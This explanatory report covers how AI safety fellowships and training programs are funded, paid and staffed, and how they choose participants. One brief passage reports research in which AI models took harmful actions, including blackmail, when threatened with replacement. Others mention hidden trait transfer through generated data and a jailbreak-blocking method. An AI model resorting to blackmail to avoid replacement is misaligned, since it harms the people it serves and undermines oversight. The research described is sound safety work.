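Small training programs such as AI Safety Camp have had trouble raising money even during the boom. Manifund also warned of possible delays at a fund, apparently the LTFF, that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. But Manifund lists a training organization founded in 2022 that has started making fast grants, which gives newcomers another place to apply.

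Government money has mostly gone to research rather than training. An Apart team won £60,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute and ARIA, a British research agency, also support a research team connected with ALTER. Such grants can support people after they leave a program, but they don't fund the next cohort.

Traditional foundations have not filled the gap either. In October 2025, ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, announced a $500 million, five-year effort called Humanity AI. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labor and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). A safety fellowship might qualify under security, but the foundations' main concern is AI's effect on workers, artists and public life.

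### Money from AI companies' owners and staff

Most of the possible new money comes from AI companies' shares. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation. When Anthropic went public later that year at a $1.5 trillion valuation, they were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund.

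Little of this money had reached training programs by late 2026, and much of it may never. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and donors may prefer global health or animal welfare. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The OpenAI Foundation has grown just as abruptly. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.5 million in 2024, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Its largest gift was $1 million to the AI Safety Fund at the Meridian Institute, which announced in May 2025 that it was dissolving. Manifund expects the foundation to spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, 33 times the nonprofit's total giving in 2024. OpenAI's restructuring made most of that increase possible by giving the foundation 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion.

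A fall in AI share prices would therefore reduce several of the new sources at the same time. Funding from Anthropic's founders, employees and public benefit fund depends on Anthropic's share price, and funding from the OpenAI Foundation depends on the share price of a close competitor. If both companies lost half their value, the founders' pledges would fall to $56 billion and the foundation's stake would also halve. That would still be far more than AI safety programs could use, but donors might postpone gifts until prices recovered, or give to causes they cared about more.

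Coefficient Giving is less exposed to AI companies but still partly depends on them. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Dustin Moskovitz's fortune at about $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures at roughly another $10 billion in late 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million, only about 2% of the combined total, into a nonprofit vehicle. The stake's value has probably risen with Anthropic's. Most of Moskovitz's wealth came from Facebook, now Meta, whose shares could also fall if investors lost faith in AI. SFF depends on cryptocurrency, which carries a different risk, but technology shares and cryptocurrency fell together in 2022.

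The donors Coefficient Giving advises offer programs limited protection against losing funding. In the roughly two years to November 2025, they gave more than $300 million, mostly to global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. Coefficient Giving's staff say they now advise dozens of other AI safety funders, which could spread the risk if those donors' fortunes come from different industries. But if they all rely on Coefficient Giving's judgment, a program it rates poorly could still lose funding from all of them.

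MATS's two-year grant should end around May 2027, shortly after many Anthropic employees become free to donate, and Kairos's ends about a year later. If share prices hold up, new donors could help replace or extend those grants. If prices fall first, programs that hired staff based on the 2024 to 2026 trend could run short of money as Apart did, but with much larger payrolls.

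## What changes when AI companies pay for fellowships?

AI companies can also pay for training directly, without waiting for their founders and employees to donate. Anthropic runs its own fellowship. OpenAI pays for fellows who can work at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes as a nonprofit. Researchers from several companies also mentor in programs their employers do not control, such as MATS.

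These arrangements overlap, because Constellation also handles applications for Anthropic's program and runs the program's Berkeley workspace. If Anthropic or OpenAI lost interest, it could end its own fellowship by not opening another round, whereas MATS would lose some mentors but keep its grants.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its fellowship program as a pilot to help mid-career engineers and scientists move into safety research. The 10 to 15 fellows would work full-time for six months from March 2025, and Anthropic did not commit to a second cohort. Over the previous year, it had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. At launch, Anthropic offered each fellow $2,100 a week. The cohort also shared a research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing power, data from human participants and similar costs.

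Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows in the program between early 2025 and autumn 2026. Fellowships now last four months, and several cohorts start each year. Anthropic advertised a stipend of $2,100 a week for its October 2025 cohort. By January 2026, it was offering $3,850 a week, 83% more, and about $15,000 a month for compute.

The cost per fellow rose much less than the weekly pay because the fellowship became shorter. A six-month fellowship on the launch terms came to about $115,000 in stipend and research costs, while a four-month fellowship on the 2026 terms comes to about $127,000. The latter is roughly three times the $40,800 that MATS said in late 2025 it would cost to add one fellow. 200 fellows would have cost Anthropic very roughly $15 million to $25 million on the various terms it has offered, if they spent their whole research budgets. The top of that range is close to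 the size of the two-year grant that MATS reportedly received from Coefficient Giving.

Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and each fellow chooses one to develop with the mentor. The subjects include interpretability, security, the welfare of AI models, and ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Some fellows build "model organisms", AI systems given a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it.

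In one project, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, but only if both had the same base model. Harmful tendencies could also spread this way, even after the researchers had carefully filtered the data.

Anthropic wants each project to end in something public, usually a paper. Fellows mostly use open-source models and the same interfaces as Anthropic's customers, which probably makes their work easier to publish than research on confidential systems. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. It now reports that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. The lower figure does not show that fellows became less productive, because a finished paper can take months to publish, and the later figure may include people who had only recently finished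 the fellowship.

The hiring figures also need careful reading. By January 2026, over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer from Anthropic. The company now says that over 35% of past fellows joined it to work on AI safety. Some people turn down offers, so both figures could be right. If the 35% figure applied to all 200 fellows, about 70 would have joined, but some of the 200 may not have finished yet. Anthropic also says it has helped many fellows find safety work elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many.

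Anthropic's fellows are not employees, and in January 2026 the company did not sponsor their visas. Applicants needed permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and had to live there during the program. This excluded many of the people the Cape Town fellowship and AI Safety Camp try to reach.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship, also a pilot, on 6 April 2026. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, with mentors from OpenAI, and should finish with substantial research such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI offers a monthly stipend and computing support, but its announcement did not give the amounts or the number of places.

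OpenAI listed priority subjects including safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and serious misuse. The fellowship was open to social scientists as well as computer scientists. Fellows receive credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams and stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in tax filings. OpenAI had already arranged a workspace and an application process with Constellation, so it probably began planning the fellowship before the article appeared, even though the timing made it look like a response to bad publicity.

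Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work after security incidents in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic kept recruiting fellows. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), published on 1 September, advertised places for January 2027. Anthropic accepted applications for that cohort until 18 October. OpenAI's fellowship was due to begin in mid-September. Its fellows work outside the company's internal systems, so a pause in training new models would not necessarily have interrupted them.

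### Google DeepMind and the value of mentors' time

Google DeepMind contributes most visibly by supplying mentors to programs that other organizations run. Its researchers mentor at MATS, and *Astra Fellowship*, a listing for Constellation's program, names DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as sources of mentors. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, DeepMind researchers also mentored in the Cape Town fellowship, which ended in April 2026 with ten fellows. AI Safety Camp lists two former participants who became interns at DeepMind itself.

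A mentor's time can be worth more than half of what a program spends to add a participant. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS scholar reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week. Mentors who said that MATS's research managers had saved them time valued an hour of their time at $690 on average. At that rate, ten weeks of mentoring would be worth $13,800 per scholar, compared with the $22,400 MATS needed to add a scholar. Not all of these mentors worked at companies, and the few who put a price on their time may not have been typical.

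MATS controls how many places company mentors get, but an Anthropic or DeepMind researcher can still use the program to get to know people the company might later hire. The company doesn't have to pay for their stipends or housing.

### Is company money steadier than grants?

Anthropic's program grew while Apart Research had to shrink and Arkose closed. Unlike a nonprofit that depends on grants, Anthropic pays for its program from a fast-growing business, can make offers without waiting for a funder's decision, and already employs the mentors. It also benefits by hiring graduates, so it has a reason to continue the program even if philanthropists lose interest in training.

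But Anthropic's fellowship program is less than two years old and has not yet operated during a downturn. Philanthropic spending on AI safety also grew rapidly over the same period, so Anthropic's expansion does not show that company money is steadier than philanthropic money.

OpenAI's history is longer and less reassuring. In mid-2023 it announced a Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the effort over four years. That December, it announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, including one-year, $150,000 fellowships for graduate students, with half the money for living costs and half for research.

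OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike complained as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader left, and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI announced the new fellowship two months later.

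The end of the Superalignment team removed the group at OpenAI with the most reason to offer another round of grants, though it does not mean that grantees lost money already promised to them. FTX stopped giving because it had no money left, whereas OpenAI gave up on a four-year plan within a year while its business was growing. A company's revenue is therefore a poor guide to how long it will support a particular program.

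Researchers can move to another company more easily than programs can. Anthropic named Leike among the potential mentors for its 2026 fellows, so newcomers could still work with him after OpenAI closed his team. A graduate student halfway through a project that depended on OpenAI's staff would have found it harder to move.

Companies can reduce this risk by pooling their money, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has done through its AI Safety Fund. For one group of grants, the fund chose from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Recipients included the University of Toronto and SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks. But this money mostly supported established researchers, and a newcomer would have needed to join one of their projects to benefit.

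Company fellowships also depend on hiring plans. Anthropic's program is partly a way to find staff, so it would be less useful to the company during a hiring freeze. A philanthropic funder can value a graduate equally whether they join Anthropic, a university or a government, but it may have less direct knowledge than the company of how good the graduates are.

Constellation hosts fellows from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside its own program, so it could be left with empty desks and too many staff if either company withdrew. The size of that risk depends on its contracts and on how much of its income comes from the companies.

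### Are the fellowships mainly a way to recruit?

Anthropic is open about wanting to hire its fellows. In its January 2026 posting, the company described a good applicant as someone who would be interested in a full-time role there, but warned that it did not guarantee offers. In an August 2025 forum discussion, one of its researchers said the program and MATS were probably the company's main recruiting pipeline for safety roles.

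Whether this is a problem depends partly on how useful safety research at these companies is. Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged his bias when he defended such jobs. He argued that whichever company builds very capable AI should have an excellent alignment team, and that some research needs direct access to the newest models. He also thought company teams were good places for inexperienced researchers to learn, and that they would often struggle to start their own organizations.

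The fellowships themselves provide only limited access of that kind. OpenAI's fellows cannot use its internal systems, and Anthropic's mostly use tools available to outsiders. Fellows benefit from daily contact with company researchers, but usually have to be hired before they can work with the company's confidential models. Nanda's point about access therefore supports taking a job at a company more than doing a fellowship there.

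MATS faced a similar dispute in 2024. It had asked its winter scholars which organizations they wanted at a career fair, and they most often chose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A reader who worked in AI policy doubted that a training program should concentrate on preparing people for companies that already attracted plenty of talent. The reader pointed out that MATS chose both the mentors and the participants, and so was partly responsible for what the participants wanted to do. By comparison, the ERA fellowship planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance, including technical governance.

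MATS replied that the survey did not ask people where they would take a job, or whether they would rather start something new. Most of the scholars were studying subjects in which AI companies had some of the world's leading teams. MATS had also approached seven potential governance mentors for summer 2023, but only one was interested. It later contacted 25 more researchers and had at least four governance mentors for summer 2024.

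MATS's answer was also partly about money. Many of its alumni who had founded or tried to found projects had struggled to raise enough. Another participant in the discussion thought a new team of three could reasonably raise $300,000, enough for about nine months, but MATS questioned whether it was that easy. When grants are scarce, graduates may join companies because they cannot find funding to do similar work elsewhere.

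MATS also cited evidence about its scholars' motives. Only 3.7% of the alumni it surveyed said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Mentors rated the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. A critic objected that many of the mentors worked at or closely with AI companies, so they might not notice if a scholar was mainly interested in prestige.

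In response, MATS compared the ratings and found that mentors at AI companies gave their scholars an average of 7.3, against 8.0 from other mentors. Of the scholars rated 5 or lower, 63% had a company mentor, compared with 27% of those rated 6 or higher. MATS thought company mentors probably judged more strictly and also had more scholars with weaker commitment. The critic thought the difference came mostly from the scholars. MATS could have tested these explanations by asking both groups of mentors to rate the same scholars.

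The 3.7% figure is more useful because it is about what people did after the program, but it comes from alumni who answered a survey and described their own jobs. The figure would not satisfy someone who thinks safety work can itself help a company sell dangerous products.

AI Safety Camp's organizers hold a similar view. They object to jobs at OpenAI and have serious concerns about jobs at other companies trying to build general AI. Remmelt Ellen worries about "safety-washing", in which a company makes a dangerous system look safe instead of limiting what it builds. He argued that some alignment techniques had mainly made OpenAI's products easier to sell. He told prospective donors that alumni going to OpenAI and DeepMind was a reason not to support the camp.

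One Anthropic fellow's project shows why people can disagree about the same research. The fellow developed a method for responding quickly to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It could block a whole class of similar attacks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says the method became a key part of its safeguards for releasing models that need stricter protection.

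Supporters can point out that Anthropic's models became harder to misuse. Someone with Ellen's views could reply that better safeguards also let Anthropic release more powerful models. If the company would have released those models without the safeguards, the fellow's work made people safer, but if it would have waited, the work may have sped up the release. Statistics on papers and jobs don't show which it would have done.

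### Who chooses the research topics?

Anthropic's fellows choose from projects that its mentors propose, so the company's priorities limit what fellows can study. Those projects may be excellent, but a company is unlikely to pay someone to campaign against its own products. AI Safety Camp, by contrast, hosts projects that aim to slow or stop AI development.

Company funding has not ruled out embarrassing findings. Anthropic fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, giving them the ability to send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Anthropic published the results and still features them when it advertises the program.

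Critics have also questioned whether all the fellows' research is about safety. In August 2025, a forum commenter objected to two recent papers. One showed that reasoning models sometimes give worse answers when they reason longer. The other described a way to train models without labeled examples, which the commenter thought would mainly make them more capable.

A defender of the program thought at least four of the round's six papers were clearly aimed at safety. He argued that research often takes unexpected directions and that fellows should be able to publish what they find. Another critic compared safety researchers at AI companies with scientists at tobacco companies, who could be sincere and still favor their employer's interests without noticing. Six papers from one early round are too few to show whether that happened at Anthropic. Outside reviewers could check by comparing all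 the projects mentors proposed with the ones fellows carried out and published.

Anthropic's fellowship program has expanded beyond safety. Rumage (2026) described it in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* as covering AI safety, security and machine learning. By September 2026, it had five tracks: safety, security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and economics and policy. Some fellows in the newer tracks may work on safety problems, but others may only help improve AI systems, so adding fellows will not always mean training more safety researchers.

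Independent programs can have narrow interests too. Interpretability accounted for 44% of the research at MATS in winter 2023–24, partly because of the mentors available. MATS worried that the program was large enough to shift the field towards its own choices, and planned to reduce interpretability's share to 35% the following summer. A nonprofit can make this kind of change without considering whether the new subjects will help it recruit staff, though it still has to persuade its funders.

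### Competition for applicants and mentors

Anthropic pays fellows far more than the main nonprofit programs do, but does not offer them more computing power. The table shows weekly stipends as monthly amounts. Anthropic's terms are from January 2026, and MATS's are for its winter 2027 cohort.

| Program | Stipend per month | Compute per month | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | About $16,700 | About $15,000 | Benefits, but no visa sponsorship |
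| Astra | $8,400 | Up to $15,000 | Visa support |
| MATS | About $6,900 | Up to $16,000 on technical tracks | Housing, travel and weekday meals |

The figures for Astra come from Constellation, which runs the program. Astra's stipend is about half of Anthropic's, and MATS's is about 40% of Anthropic's, although MATS also provides free housing in Berkeley or London, which makes up part of the difference. The compute budgets became similar only recently, as MATS offered much less in summer 2026.

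These programs probably want many of the same people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post, puts MATS, Astra and both company fellowships in its most advanced group of technical programs. The author compiled the list with Claude's help and called the placements "somewhat vibes based", so it is only weak evidence of direct competition. Asking people with offers from more than one program which they chose and why would give better evidence.

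The nonprofits have raised their stipends, as they would if they were competing with Anthropic. For winter 2023–24, Constellation copied MATS's rate of $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. Constellation's Astra fellowship now pays 75% more, and MATS has gone back to $40 an hour. But living costs also rose, and larger grants gave both organizations more to spend, so Anthropic's pay may not have caused the increases.

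Competition for mentors is harder to measure because one researcher can help several programs. In autumn 2023, MATS tested its research manager system with scholars working under Ethan Perez, who was also among the potential mentors for Anthropic's 2026 cohorts. He could have mentored in both programs, but hours with Anthropic fellows would leave him less time for MATS scholars. Some MATS mentors said in the winter 2023–24 survey that they would otherwise have mentored elsewhere, so programs were already competing for their time before Anthropic started its own program.

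The companies' influence could grow if philanthropic money became scarce again. When MATS needed to save money in 2023, it cut its stipend by a quarter and still filled its cohort. The same cut today would leave MATS paying $1,200 a week, less than a third of what Anthropic offers. Some applicants would still prefer MATS for its mentors or its independence, but MATS could no longer rely on a survey of alumni from 2023 to judge how low a stipend applicants would accept.

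## What does unstable funding do to the choice of participants and the quality of a cohort?

When money is short, most programs can pay for fewer people. A shortage may also change who takes part, because offers arrive late, stipends fall below what some applicants can live on, or overworked staff choose hastily and rely on credentials. Programs have published data on places and acceptance rates, but most of the evidence about quality is testimony from organizers. Some of these effects are only plausible guesses.

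### Fewer places and later offers

For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 participants, while MATS expected to take 80. Money was one limit, but MATS also valued some mentors' research more than others', and a cohort of 223 would have needed more offices and research managers.

A program with less money can also end up with a larger cohort. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the volunteer-run ninth edition had the most participants in the camp's history, 159, and the fewest staff, two. An extra participant in an online camp costs little if the organizers work unpaid, so the organizers absorbed the shortage by giving up pay and free time instead of cutting places.

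Late funding can leave applicants unsure which mentors will take part and how many places there will be. While raising money for its summer 2024 cohort, MATS had announced only some of its mentors and hoped to name more as it confirmed funding. It expected to admit at most 61 people before it found the rest of the money. It later had 95 mentor evaluations from that cohort, so unless many fellows had two evaluations, it must have admitted far more people than it first expected.

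Strong applicants may accept offers elsewhere while a program waits for a grant. This claim is based on reasoning rather than evidence. To measure the effect, a program would have to record who withdrew, when and why.

### Lower stipends

Pivotal, another research fellowship, has published a calculator that helps people decide whether to apply. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the calculation comes to roughly this:

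value of applying = chance of acceptance × (stipend + other benefits − income given up) + £10 for what the applicant learns − cost of the time spent applying

One of its fictional applicants is a professional with a 10% chance of getting in. She would give up £16,000 in income, values the fellowship's other benefits at £10,000 and spends time worth £180 on the application. With a stipend of £7,500, she would lose about £20 on average by applying. With the £9,500 that Pivotal pays senior fellows, she would gain £180. A student who has only a 2% chance but would give up just £3,000 should apply at the lower stipend, and even at £5,500.

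In this model, a lower stipend discourages people with good salaries first. But the model counts every pound equally, and Pivotal warns that a lower income means smaller savings for one person and unpaid rent for another. People without savings might have to turn down a fellowship that looks worthwhile on the calculator. The evidence on how many do is poor, because MATS's survey about its stipend cut could not reach people who had stayed away because of the pay.

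The cut may have lasted long after the shortage ended. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month, or about $29 an hour for full-time work, plus housing. This is close to the $30 it paid in winter 2023–24, although MATS had much more money by 2026.

AI Safety Camp pays research leads first, then team members in low-income countries, and the remaining team members only if money is left. Chris Leong, who led a project, said his stipend eased his worries about money and let him concentrate on the work. The camp could learn something about the effect of stipends by comparing how often the 42 team members it paid in the tenth edition finished their projects with how often the 81 it turned down for stipends did. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups lived in countries with different costs and wages.

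### Less time to choose

The most direct testimony that money affected quality comes from Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, who considered the third and fourth editions the weakest and said both had run on very little money. But he also said that he was burned out during the third, and that the pandemic forced the organizers to move the fourth online at short notice. He thought stable funding would let organizers plan ahead and commit fully to the work.

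Even these editions did some good. One team from the third edition later received $240,000 in grants. Leong attended the fourth camp, in 2020, and found its discussions extremely valuable.

In the ninth edition, the volunteer organizers settled for good-enough decisions about which projects to accept. Linda Linsefors also said that underfunding had left the camp understaffed, and that more staff could have helped research leads improve their projects. Her account describes a specific effect of the shortage, but she was asking for donations when she gave it.

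She explained in the discussion of the AI Safety Camp appeal that the camp's bar for participants is low by choice, not for lack of money. The camp deliberately takes people whom more selective programs miss, and some of them later get into MATS. Participants' average experience would therefore probably still be lower if the camp had more money.

A rise in applications can overload reviewers even when funding is plentiful. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, reports that staff at programs with thousands of applicants have very little time for each one, and that most of these staff distrust AI systems as reviewers. However, MATS used language models to grade the first two stages of its summer 2026 admissions process, and mentors reviewed the applicants who reached the third.

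In 2025, SPAR rejected an applicant who blogs as yeedrag, even though two mentors wanted to work with them. The mentors were surprised and got in touch, and SPAR's organizers at Kairos corrected the mistake. Kairos had only three employees until spring 2026, so understaffing may have contributed, but one mistake is not enough to show that.

### Do programs fall back on credentials?

Busy reviewers might give more weight to degrees and published papers because they are quick to check. MATS's 2023 figures provide a small test of this. According to MATS, 23% of participants in the summer cohort had a PhD or were working towards one, compared with 28% in the winter cohort, after it cut its stipend. Each cohort had about 60 people, so the difference is only a few people and could easily be chance.

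Applicants also became better qualified while funding was growing. The share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, according to the table in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The accompanying text describes a decline, apparently because the figure for summer 2026 is 8%. But the education levels for that summer add up to just 75% of applicants, so they may not be comparable with earlier ones.

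Employers want experienced people partly for reasons that have little to do with grants. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior staff was making organizations extremely selective. An employer with nobody free to supervise a beginner will prefer someone who can already work alone, and a training program that wants its graduates to find jobs may select participants for the same ability.

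MATS's scoring system for summer 2026 also favored applicants with relevant experience. For the largest track, research skills counted for 50 of 100 points, and MATS multiplied those points by 0.60 if the applicant's experience was in a distant field. Someone from such a field with perfect research skills would therefore lose 20 points. MATS used this system during a boom, so programs can favor people who already know the field even when money isn't short.

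Most fellows still seem to be doing their first AI safety fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, only 12.4% had done another one before.

### What acceptance rates show

The table combines MATS's published figures with calculations from its admissions data. The number of fellows in summer 2025 comes from MATS's *Summer 2025*, and the number of offers for summer 2026 from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Dashes mark missing figures.

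| MATS cohort | Applications | Places or offers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,220 | 37–61 expected | 3–5% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 completed | 80 expected | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 completed | 98 | 7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 completed | At least 117 offers | At least 9% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 6% |

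These rates depend on who counts as an applicant. For summer 2025, MATS accepted about 7% of people who completed every stage of the application and 4.3% of those who started an application.

The acceptance rate does not follow funding closely. MATS accepted a larger share of applicants in the lean winter of 2023–24 than in the well-funded summer of 2026, because applications had grown about fivefold while places had only doubled. A budget cut can also lower the rate even if the applicants are the same. If MATS had had money for only 63 offers in summer 2026, its rate would have fallen from 5.7% to 2.9%.

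AI Safety Camp accepts a far larger share of applicants than Pivotal, which expects to accept about 3.5%. If the 32 teams in the camp's tenth edition were about as large as those in the ninth, it had room for 160 to 200 people, or roughly 40–50% of its 405 applicants. Pivotal guesses that acceptance rates across the field stayed roughly level for two years because programs grew along with interest, as Pivotal did from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on its author's unpublished research, that many fellowships now accept fewer than 3%.

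A low acceptance rate can also result from the same people applying to many programs. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship has 40 places. Every fellowship receives 1,000 applications and accepts 4%. But there are 200 places in total, so if each place goes to a different person, 20% of applicants get in somewhere. If the same people had each applied to only one fellowship, each fellowship would have received about 200 applications and accepted 20%.

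Applicants do apply widely. Yeedrag applied to seven programs, spent about 60 hours on the applications and received three offers. MATS rejected yeedrag despite a perfect score on its coding test, while Astra and ERA made offers. Programs evidently look for different things, so a rejection from one is weak evidence of an applicant's chances at another.

### Why places go unfilled

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. This finding comes from the same unpublished research as the 3% estimate, whose author had worked in the field for only four months. The review doesn't give the number of empty places. A program with thousands of applicants could still fail to fill its cohort for several reasons.

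Programs may leave places unfilled because too few applicants meet their requirements. The review suggests this explanation for governance fellowships. Government jobs may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, so fellowships that prepare people for these jobs have to look for applicants who could be hired. In technical fellowships, mentors may prefer an empty place to spending months supervising someone they have doubts about. Hurried reviewers may also reject people who would have met the standard.

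Overlapping offers could leave places empty even if there were plenty of good applicants. Suppose all five fellowships in the example make offers to the same 20 people. Those people hold 100 offers but can accept only 20, so 80 of the 200 places are left empty. The programs can fill them from waiting lists if there is time. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, half the number it made offers to. But if a late grant delays a program's offers, the people on its waiting list may have already gone elsewhere.

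If a program can't fill the places it has, funding more places will not enlarge its cohort. The program might do better to hire reviewers, recruit mentors or agree on offer dates with similar programs. A small funding cut might not shrink its cohort either, whereas MATS, whose mentors want more fellows than it can take, would lose fellows immediately.

### Does scarcity improve a cohort?

A program that chooses its participants well should lose the weakest first when it has to shrink. MATS's growth from 60 participants to about 100 seems to fit the reverse pattern, since Oliver Habryka thought its typical participant was getting worse during that time. MATS disagreed, reporting in a forum discussion in late 2025 that mentors' ratings, graduates' jobs and scores on the CodeSignal coding test had all consistently improved.

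Habryka thought these measures mainly reflected skill at machine learning. He suspected that ratings had risen because MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted that skill, and he asked whether individual mentors' ratings had changed over time. He also thought that about half the participants could no longer explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS disagreed with him about that, but agreed that a growing number of its mentors cared mostly about how well participants carried out research, which it considered a good thing.

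A MATS mentor in the discussion thought that most of the projects at a recent poster session were shallow, and that participants' careers benefited more from visible results than from months of careful thinking. Another commenter suspected that participants skipped strategy discussions because they were competing for extension funding. If so, the way MATS distributes money could change what a cohort learns even when funding is plentiful.

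MATS's own figures do not show a steady rise in mentors' ratings. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026), part of an unsigned MATS analysis of its admissions, gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The last cohort began after the forum discussion, so the latest averages available then were the first three, which were nearly flat. MATS may have been thinking of a longer period or of technical ratings alone. It also kept its ratings about level while admitting more people, which is an achievement.

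The coding test is weak evidence for either side, because a cohort with higher scores is not necessarily a better one. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) found that, in three cohorts, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, who mostly have good scores.

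Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for their commitment to AI safety, which gives Habryka's view some support. The correlations were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. But someone who gets into MATS with a poor coding score probably has other strengths, such as commitment, so this pattern could appear among fellows even if coding skill and commitment were unrelated among applicants.

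Mentors' ratings of commitment may not measure commitment separately from the other qualities they rate. Mentors rate participants on knowledge of the subject, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment, and MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that all four ratings mostly rise and fall together. A mentor who likes someone's research may rate them highly on everything. Habryka's claim would be easier to test if an outsider asked each cohort the same questions about AI risk.

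These figures suggest how much a smaller cohort could gain, though none of them compares a lean cohort with a well-funded one. In MATS (2026), an overview of the same analysis, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Suppose it explained 25%, and ratings averaged 7.5 with a standard deviation of one point. If MATS used this information to cut a cohort of 120 to the most promising 60, the average rating would rise to about 7.9, while the 60 people it turned away would have averaged about 7.1.

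## What does unstable funding do to mentors and program staff?

A program that receives a large grant can offer more stipends within weeks, but it can't add mentors that quickly. People usually need years of research experience before they can supervise a newcomer, and most people with that experience already have jobs. When a program loses its funding, the people who run it may lose their jobs, but most mentors work elsewhere and keep theirs.

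### How many people can one mentor supervise?

Even a small group of fellows takes up a lot of a mentor's week. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the mentor of one theoretical stream planned to hold a one-hour individual meeting with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting every week. Meetings would take three hours a week with one fellow and six with four, not counting time spent reading drafts and answering messages. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that also mentors MATS fellows, two or three hours a week per fellow is not unusual.

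Extensions add to mentors' workload. If a mentor's two fellows both stay for another six months and the mentor takes two more in the next cohort, the mentor supervises four people. The mentor may meet with the first two less often, but those meetings continue.

In winter 2023–24, 95% of the mentors MATS surveyed said an additional participant would have taken time away from their own research. A program could ask its mentors to take more people anyway, or recruit less experienced mentors, but fellows would probably learn less. In a MATS alumni survey, the mentors alumni found least valuable generally had very little time or had done less mentoring.

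Employers in the field have a similar problem. John Teichman, who conducted the 23 interviews with employers and funders for MATS in late 2025, concluded that a senior researcher can supervise only a few junior people before supervision gets worse, even if there is money to hire more. AI tools had not solved this. Interviewees said that junior engineers often accepted badly designed code from AI systems, which someone then had to rewrite. The main exceptions were some large organizations where senior staff had time to supervise more people but internal rules limited hiring.

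MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and most of them did technical work. Teichman summarized his impressions instead of counting answers, so it is unclear how many of the 23 described a shortage of supervisors. MATS also has an interest in the finding, because it trains people to work with less supervision and asked for donations at the end of the article. But the mentor survey is consistent with the finding, and the two shortages are connected because a researcher who spends more time training new employees has less time for fellows. A boom can therefore increase the demand for supervision from employers and training programs at once.

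### What do mentors get in return?

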